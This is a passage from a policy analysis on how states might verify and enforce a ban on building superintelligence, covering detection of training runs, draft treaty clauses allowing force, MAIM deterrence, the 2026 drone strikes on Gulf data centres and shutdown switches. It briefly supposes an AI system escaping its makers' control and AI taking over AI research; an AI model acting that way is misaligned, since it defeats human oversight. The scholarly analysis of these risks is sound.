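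This is strong evidence that training has a recognisable electrical pattern, but weaker evidence that inspectors could police an agreement, because the probe has to be close to the chip and a forbidden run would use thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole data centre. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, not a working site, and other kinds of computing can produce a similar rhythm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of a chip's supply current to test whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared.

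Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and remains uncertain how well they would work together. The most promising methods for known companies are automated, such as software that reads their code and flags new training techniques. Inspectors would have to check that all the code went through the software and that nobody had found a way to fool it. They could also review the code for every large run on monitored chips. A secret group that had discovered a better technique would then reveal it by using it on those chips, but could still use it on chips nobody had found.

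### Which mistake would be likelier

Suppose 1,000 buildings could each hold a secret cluster of about 1,000 chips, and ten of them do. Agencies working from outside notice 30% of the real projects and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent buildings. They would find three projects and miss seven, and about 20 of the 23 buildings they suspected, or 87%, would be innocent. The percentages are invented, but the result would be similar whenever violations were rare and small sites looked alike.

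Inspections would correct false positives much better than false negatives. Anyone who walks into a data centre can see what it is, so inspectors who visited the 23 suspects could clear most or all of the 20 innocent ones. They would not find the seven projects that intelligence had missed, because they would not know where to look. With good access, false negatives would therefore be much more likely than false positives. Bollfrass found a similar imbalance in nuclear estimates since the 1960s.

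Without access, false positives would become a serious danger, especially at large sites. An agency could correctly identify a rival's 100 MW data centre but wrongly conclude that the rival was training a forbidden model there. Leaders who were certain about the building might then become just as certain about its purpose. Even inspections might not reassure a government that was already convinced, as they failed to do over Iraq in 2003. The technology to put a hundred chips in a shipping container already exists, and they would be about as easy to move as the mobile laboratories Iraq was wrongly believed to have.

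How much the missed projects would matter depends on their size. A group with 1,000 chips and the methods of 2025 could exceed the 10^24-operation limit in a month, but it would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations, which 100,000 chips could finish in a month. If superintelligence requires training on that larger scale, agencies could miss many small projects without missing a dangerous one. If better algorithms make it possible with 1,000 chips, one of the small projects that agencies are most likely to miss could build it.

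## Draft treaty clauses that would allow force against a forbidden AI project

No international agreement forbids states to build superintelligence. The United States and China, whose support any such agreement would need, have agreed only to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents. Presidents Trump and Xi decided in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they scheduled the next talks for November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to share with each other.

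In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. No written statement from the meeting mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance. The White House also has an accord with leading AI companies, though it commits no other state. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

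### From a proposed airstrike to a draft treaty

The best-known proposal to enforce a halt to large AI training runs by bombing came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments should stop such runs everywhere and, if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war between nations, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the airstrike passage as an example of the belief that an agreement would need military enforcement, and disputes that belief.

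Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a fuller case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Its notes also advise against starting with smaller steps that would let AI research continue. The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

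Scher and colleagues, at the same institute, published their more detailed version in November 2025. Its clause on force is almost identical to the one in *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, but it gives the United States and China much more control. They accept that no government is ready to sign it, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make work on AI more open. The incident channel of 2026 would be an early such step.

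### What Articles X to XII provide

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Under it, a technical body would coordinate inspections and collect information.

Article X relies mainly on the members' own intelligence agencies. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, and not to deliberately hide anything from them. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Any member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, based on "credible information". If the council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections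 a year unless the council raised the limit.

Article XI deals with disputes. A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the accuser could take it to the council. If the council found a breach, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

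Article XII defines those actions, which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attack. A member could act if it had "credible evidence" that a state or other group was working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to. Force would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could not use the action as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a government.

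The attacker would also have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ended, once the target verifiably gave up or destroyed its chips, or once the attacker decided that the threat had passed. The council would then review whether the action had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

### One accusation, followed through the draft

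Suppose American analysts think there is a 60% chance that a new building abroad contains 10,000 H100 chips and is secretly being used to train a forbidden model. They have satellite images of its cooling equipment, records of its steady power use and an account from an engineer who has fled the country.

If the building is in an ordinary member state, the procedure could work well. Suppose the United States asks for an inspection, China agrees, and inspectors go in the next day. If they find a cryptocurrency mine, the accusation is disproved before anyone has used force. If they find the chips, the council can have them removed. A written complaint would be slower, with five days for a reply and one more for access. That is about twice as long as 10,000 chips would need to exceed the draft's training limit. The delay would matter less for a run 100 times larger than the limit, which would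 take the same chips almost ten months.

If the building is in China, the Chinese government can refuse the inspection, because the council decides by consensus. It can apparently also block a finding that it has broken the agreement, because the draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions, a word it does not define, and gives no other voting rule for findings of a breach. But the United States would not have to wait for the council. It could judge its own evidence credible, sabotage or bomb the building, and then block any finding that it had acted wrongly. China could do the same to an American data centre.

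A country outside the agreement has not promised to answer complaints or admit inspectors, though it might invite them if the building held no forbidden project. If it refused, the United States could impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council before attacking, or skip those steps by declaring an emergency. The United States might still be acting on the original 60% estimate, because no inspector would have checked the building. If governments attacked on many such estimates, and the estimates were accurate, two in five attacks would hit a building with no forbidden project.

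### Where the clauses strain

The draft does not define "credible evidence". It requires credible information for an inspection and credible evidence for an attack, so the stated standard for an attack is hardly higher than the one for an inspection. The 2002 estimate on Iraq also described Curveball as credible. The attacker has to state publicly what it is attacking and why, but it does not have to publish its evidence, so outsiders would be unable to check whether the accusation was true.

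The draft presumes that unauthorised work beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company could therefore train a commercial chatbot legally in a country that never joined the treaty, and still expose that country to attack if the training exceeded those limits.

The council's voting rule makes inspections hardest to obtain where they would matter most, because under the draft the United States or China could block any inspection alone, including one of its own territory or an ally's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The version on the book's website avoids the veto by having a 15-member council approve inspections by majority, but the United States and China would then have to accept that other members could outvote them. Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto because they think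 an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of each.

Members would promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action or treat it as aggression, provided that the action was "measured" and met the draft's other requirements. A government whose data centre has been bombed will probably say that the attack did not meet them. If the council later agreed, it could penalise the attacker, but the draft provides no compensation for the victim.

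Taiwan could be an especially dangerous case. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips, China claims the island, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. If Taiwan declined, China could accuse it of hiding a forbidden project and claim a right to act under Article XII. The draft forbids seizing territory on this pretext, but China would have a veto over the review.

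### The precedents and the case for an explicit clause

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the Desert Fox bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Article XII. These cases show that governments sometimes attack suspected weapons programmes without a treaty clause permitting it. They are less encouraging models for an agreement that depends on inspection, because inspectors lost access after the bombing in both Iraq and Iran. If a bombed country also shut out AI inspectors, the coalition could not certify that the forbidden work had ended, and the attacker would have to decide for itself when to stop.

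Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could leave force unmentioned, as similar treaties often do. They prefer an explicit clause because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences of a breach. Writing down the right to use force also lets them limit it. They describe narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed.

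Critics could use written limits to hold an attacker to account. But a written right to use force can also help a government justify an attack it already wants to make, as Britain did in 2003 when it cited old Security Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq.

Other enforcement methods would require less military force. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside data centres that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. New chips could instead stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Governments could also move important equipment to third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. The draft does not require any of these measures when a country withdraws, although it allows research into chips that the council could disable remotely.

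### Whether the clause would be legal

Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Most such attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering competition over present-day AI, and a system that might kill everyone would be a far greater danger. But self-defence would still be hard to claim, because even a loose test of imminence requires an anticipated attack. Scher and colleagues mainly fear an accident in which a system escapes its makers' control, and a government that causes an accident has not attacked anyone.

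Consent is a better argument for using force against members, who would have accepted Article XII when they joined, though lawyers dispute whether such advance consent is valid. A 1960 treaty on Cyprus shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. It let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone if they could not act together, but solely to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup. Lawyers have disputed ever since whether the treaty permitted force at all, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

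Consent cannot justify an attack on a country that never joined, because under the law of treaties an agreement binds only the states that accept it. Members could not make such an attack lawful by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter duties priority over those in any other treaty. Article XII could still stop members from complaining about the attack.

Article XV of the draft requires a country leaving the agreement to give twelve months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters during that time. The country would also be open to Protective Actions after it left. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Security Council's treatment of North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 and came under UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But North Korea had to obey the Council because it was a UN member, regardless of whether it had left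 the NPT, and the Council's 2006 resolution authorised sanctions but not force.

The safest legal route is through the Security Council, which could order all UN members to observe limits on AI training and authorise force against a state that refused. However, the United States and China could not pass such a resolution alone. Under the draft, an appeal to the Council is only one of the measures an attacker might try first, and the attacker could still go ahead if the Council refused.

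The mildest Protective Actions are more likely to be lawful. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as a use of force, though it could still be unlawful if it amounted to coercive interference in the rival's affairs. The legality of physical sabotage is more doubtful, and many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force.

### Whether fear would make enforcement unnecessary

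Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement would need little enforcement if governments understood the danger of racing to build superintelligence. The usual case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and they think this same assumption makes the race dangerous for everyone. Rivals might attack before the project was finished, its makers might lose control of such a powerful system, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected others to.

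Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs like these for each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even fairly weak verification could give each side enough trust to keep the agreement. Katzke and Futerman therefore think enforcement would rarely be needed, although they add that fear of war "may be enforcement enough". They too rely on the possibility of an attack, but see no need to write it into the agreement.

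The result changes if one government thinks it can control superintelligence and values winning the race at 12 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 12q + (1 − q), or 1 + 11q, which is more than the 10q from holding back, whatever the rival does. Better verification would not help, because this government would race even if it were certain its rival was holding back.

A government that fears superintelligence may still race to build it if it doesn't trust its rivals enough. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, although it would prefer that neither country did.

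Scher and colleagues want force available because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. They judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. In November 2026 Trump's public statements still showed little of the fear on which the trust dilemma depends. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. But he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

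If a government values winning at 12, the threat of attack could replace fear as its reason to hold back. If it trusted its rival to hold back, it would hold back too once the expected loss from being attacked exceeded 2, because racing would then be worth less than the 10 it could get by keeping the agreement.

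## Whether threats and strikes could stop a forbidden AI project

A threat of attack can deter a government only if the attack would probably work and the government believes its rivals would carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers already face roughly this kind of threat from one another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs no treaty in its simplest form, because each state would independently threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

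The name MAIM echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each deterred a nuclear attack by protecting enough weapons to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before its rival had attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looked stronger in September 2025, before a second war that left Iran's uranium still unaccounted for. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

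### The reasoning behind MAIM

The theory assumes that governments can recognise a rival's bid for dominance, that they can sabotage it, that they would, and that each of them knows this about the others. They would act out of fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. If that state lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next.

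A state that saw such a project would start by spying on it, then covertly sabotage its training runs, and physically attack data centres only if milder steps failed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss this escalation ladder beforehand, so that a rival does not mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals verify that a site runs ordinary services.

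### Seeing a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, disputes the assumption that rivals could detect a bid for superintelligence in time. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold accepts that governments can count chips and data centres, but doubts that these reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A false alarm is also possible, since American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence.

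Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and that dozens of laboratories and work sites are hard to watch at once. Spying could also speed up the race, since an agent who knows enough to judge a rival's progress could steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also say that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. MAIM therefore doesn't create the visibility problem, but it doesn't solve it either. A government that cannot tell when its rival has crossed the line cannot reliably carry out its threat, and may do so by mistake.

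### Reaching the targets

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises an objection to MAIM that he made with two fellow RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They question whether the United States or China could do enough damage, arguing that without nuclear weapons neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

The number of targets matters because a project may survive at any site the attacker misses. If the project could continue from any one of 20 sites, and each attack independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 20 would be about 12% (0.9^20).

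In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja describe AI development as unusually vulnerable. The most advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of leading chips for months or years. These points make it plausible that a rival could disrupt one leading training run, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop a large country's whole AI industry, which is the subject of RAND's objection.

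### Deciding to attack

A state able to sabotage a rival's project may still decide not to. Mazarr thinks intelligence on AI progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge over years, through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. If he is right, leaders would never face one clear moment when they had to strike or accept defeat.

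The motive to attack may also be weaker than MAIM assumes. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could never rehearse the operation for real, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random, or deliver bombs by other means. A country that kept its nuclear deterrent would have less reason to start a war over another country's AI.

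Fearon's argument depends on how capable the AI becomes. He doubts that anything short of near-universal mind control could guarantee success against a determined nuclear state, while Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Mueller, in the same volume, points out that even if Fearon is right, leaders will act on what they believe. Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let American companies lead, then copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would undermine it by bombing those companies.

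Critics have also complained that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, is a clear red line, and that vaguer threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But the United States would notice at once if an attack shut down its power grid, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI systems without any outward sign.

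### Whether the target would back down

Even a believable threat may not deter a government from pursuing a forbidden AI project. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a government whose project is sabotaged loses no more than it would have lost by stopping the project itself, so it might as well try.

A simple calculation illustrates this objection. Suppose success is worth 100 to the racing state, holding back and being stopped are both worth zero, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the project. Racing is then worth 20 on average, which is better than holding back. The threat deters only if being stopped leaves the state more than 25 worse off than holding back, because 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 25 = 0. Destroyed chips or a wider war could do that much harm, but a cautious rival is least likely to carry out a threat of wider war.

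Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without deterring completely. They argue that a state that expected sabotage would spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project, and that it might choose safer research methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for recursion. If it refused inspections and hardened its sites despite repeated warnings, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile. This last claim is doubtful, because a government may harden its data centres simply to protect them from bombing, as Mazarr recommends the United States do.

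Mazarr worries most that the two sides would watch each other so closely for signs of danger that they created a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each could strike solely because it feared the other was about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this pressure comes from the race, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. Their reply is strongest if governments adopt those measures, which the United States and China have not yet done.

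### The CNAS study and what the press made of it

On 27 August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. One of its nine recommendations is an exercise to work out in what circumstances, and how, Washington might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others include opening diplomatic channels with China on AI, tracking the inputs and performance of leading systems, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. The study also weakens the case for war to prevent AGI, because it argues that neither country would automatically dominate the other by building it, since that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power.

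Coverage of the study focused on the military options. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as Stokes's advice, but the passage quoted below it calls missile and bomb attacks "the final option", after spying and sabotage, and the most dangerous one. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also presents an option in the study as a proposal.

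At the launch, Stokes went somewhat further than listing options neutrally. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relies on a South China Morning Post report, he wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI. He reportedly also argued that Washington should begin assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. That would be preparation for a possible attack, though not a call for one.

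Critics objected to treating the idea as respectable. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that strikes would risk war between nuclear powers. It added that if governments could label one another's computing centres, chip plants and power grids strategic threats, no country's digital infrastructure would be safe. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally entitled to bomb American data centres, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI. The website Futurism, quoted by Azernews, said AGI "remains a fantasy".

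Verification is the question an exercise could usefully test. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND already runs, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AGI crisis. Players limited to the evidence a government could realistically have might find that it never justified a strike. But a government that seemed to be planning attacks could frighten China into hiding its projects, which would make that evidence worse.

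### The drone attacks in the Gulf

The only real test so far of what weapons do to large commercial data centres came on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

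The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the attack disabled two of them. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services went down. Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon was making progress at the Emirati sites by the evening of 3 March, but services in the UAE and Bahrain were still disrupted on 11 March.

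The attack is good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, because a few drones interrupted services across two countries for at least ten days. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that data centre owners prepare for hackers and natural disasters but not for military attack, and that sites the size of small cities are hard to hide and very expensive to defend. Analysts at West Point's Modern War Institute expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets.

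The attacks on these cloud facilities are much weaker evidence that bombing could stop AI development. The facilities served ordinary customers, and no public report mentions an advanced model in training there. According to Brookings, Iran's state media claimed that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because the site supported American military operations. But The Intercept (2026) reported that nobody knew whether the attacks had hindered the American or Israeli armed forces' use of AI. TechRadar's later statement that the attacks knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline therefore goes beyond the evidence.

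The attackers also had an easier task than a state enforcing an AI agreement would have. Iran wanted to disrupt buildings that their owner was not hiding. To stop a forbidden project, a state would have to find the right buildings, then destroy enough chips or keep the sites closed long enough to prevent the owner from continuing elsewhere.

### What would survive a strike

A state could destroy the data centre that trained an AI model and still leave copies of the model elsewhere. A model consisting of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable hard drive. Enriched uranium is different because Iran can move it from one tunnel to another but cannot copy it.

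An unfinished model can survive too, because developers regularly save their progress. If a training run needed 100 days on 100,000 chips, and an attack after 60 days destroyed half the chips, the rest could finish the work in another 80 days from a saved copy kept elsewhere. The run would end 40 days late. Without a copy, it would have to start again and would end 160 days late. If the attack destroyed every chip and replacements took a year, even a project with a copy would lose a year.

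The project's staff would usually survive a strike too, and they would remember what had worked. An attacker could kill researchers, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists, but knowledge of AI has spread much further than knowledge of bomb design, through published research and commercial experience. Hundreds of companies could employ the survivors.

A strike could do lasting harm by destroying chips, because only a few factories make the best ones and a country under embargo might be unable to replace what it lost. A large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, and big electrical transformers can take more than two years to arrive, but a government in a hurry can move faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. That speed depended on having the chips, so destroying or withholding chips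 matters more than destroying buildings.

For the same reason, a country with many chips could recover from a heavy attack. If it had a million H100s spread over many sites and lost 90% of them, it would still have 100,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A country with 20,000 chips in one building could lose its whole programme in one attack.

### Small countries, nuclear states and founding powers

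Force is most likely to work against a weak country that has stayed outside the agreement, such as one with a single large data centre full of imported chips. But its opponents could also put pressure on it without force. Its suppliers could refuse to sell it new chips and spare parts, and if a foreign company owned the site, that company's government could order the company to stop. The best argument for a strike would be speed, since an embargo takes months to have an effect and a forbidden training run on 10,000 chips could exceed the draft agreement's limit in about three days. But a strike after the run had finished would probably miss copies of the model stored elsewhere.

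A strong non-member might have nuclear weapons, a domestic chip industry or both. Fearon thinks that even a country with far superior AI could put only limited pressure on a nuclear state over something that state considered vital. Consistent with this, no state has attacked North Korea's nuclear programme since its first test, and the Soviet Union did not attack China's in 1969. A nuclear state with a weak AI industry might also start a war itself. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war to falling hopelessly behind if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An enforcement plan therefore has to consider whom such a state might attack, as well as how others would restrain it.

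Enforcement would be hardest if one of the founding powers broke the agreement. Under the draft, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The United States would also have the most sites to hit, since it hosted nearly three in four of the leading AI clusters in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Both countries have nuclear weapons, so China could not bomb most of those clusters without starting a war that might destroy China too, and the United States would face a similar risk if it attacked Chinese sites.

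If one founding power cheated, the other's most believable threat would be to resume its own AI work. That would punish the cheat but also end the agreement. The prospect of losing the agreement would restrain a government that wanted to avoid superintelligence, but not one that expected to win the race.

### Stopping a project without bombing it

Governments have several other means of stopping or slowing an AI project, and most carry less risk of war.

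| Means | Works best against | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air or missile strikes | A weak state with one or two known sites | Hours | War, and copies of the model survive |
| Covert sabotage | A project that spies have already penetrated | Days to months | The owner may repair the damage |
| Chip denial | States that import their chips | Months to years | Smuggling and existing stocks |
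| Wider sanctions | States that depend on foreign trade | Months to years | Slower than a training run |
| Shared shutdown switches | Members that have accepted them | Minutes to days | Do not reach hidden chips |

American export controls already restrict China's access to chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real purpose of these controls is to limit advanced AI. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 chips to train, and cites forecasts that the number needed could rise to millions by 2030. If the most dangerous models need that many, a country cut off from the main chip factories will find it hard to build one.

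A chip embargo would delay a forbidden AI project, but not indefinitely, because better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips needed. If computing needs keep falling threefold each year, a country limited to 100,000 chips could do two years from now what would take 900,000 today.

Sanctions have a mixed record in the nuclear cases. They helped persuade Libya to settle, but Iran kept enriching uranium under years of UN sanctions. They would take even longer to affect an AI project that already had its chips and electricity. Their most likely use is to make a government reconsider before it builds a large site.

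Shutdown arrangements could work much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival powers share control of off-switches, similar to those Scher and colleagues mention. A switch would also make mistakes less harmful. In the earlier example, striking a real programme gained 60 units and striking an innocent factory lost 20, so an attack was justified only if the probability that the target was real exceeded 25%. If leaders could turn the chips off and restore them after an inspection, a mistake might lose only 2 units. The threshold would fall to 2/(2 + 60), or about 3%, so governments could act on much weaker evidence without killing anyone.

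But nobody has built such a system on an international scale. Hospitals and banks may rely on the same chips as an AI laboratory, so a false alarm could still do harm. A rival might also threaten to use the switch in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Requiring several countries' consent would reduce that danger but would also let an ally of the offender block a shutdown. A government planning to cheat would also collect chips without switches, so switches are most useful between members that still want the agreement to work.

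### Making an attack seem less necessary

Mazarr would rather reduce the fear that leads to preventive war than use it as the basis for a system of threats. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not expect either country to trust the promise alone, so he would add better intelligence, enough investment to keep the two roughly level, and protection for society and the AI industry. With these measures, governments would know more about their rivals and have less to lose from being slightly behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and do not try to win or slow the AI race.

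These proposals conflict with the draft agreement as well as with MAIM. If the United States spread out and defended its data centres, China would have less hope of a successful strike and might be less tempted to try one. But China would also find the sites harder to watch, and harder to disable if the United States broke the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening data centres for roughly this reason. Mazarr's approach is safer if the main danger is a war over AI, but it offers much less protection against superintelligence itself, because both countries would keep developing AI.

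Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be less dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so reaching AGI sooner and more openly could make the rivals less likely to miscalculate. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. He also fears that a state would feel compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which competitors seldom offer voluntarily.

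Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, suggest making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, and admit only those that complied. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. This would help an analyst work out what a newly found data centre was for, but it would not settle whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

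The American policy group IFP wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying limits. Analysts at NIPP, a Washington think tank focused on nuclear strategy, think AI is unsuited to arms control that counts and caps weapons, because it is a general-purpose technology. They also suspect that China would gain by catching up while the leader was slowed. But preparing verification would not commit either country to a limit, and both would learn what they could check before deciding what to promise.
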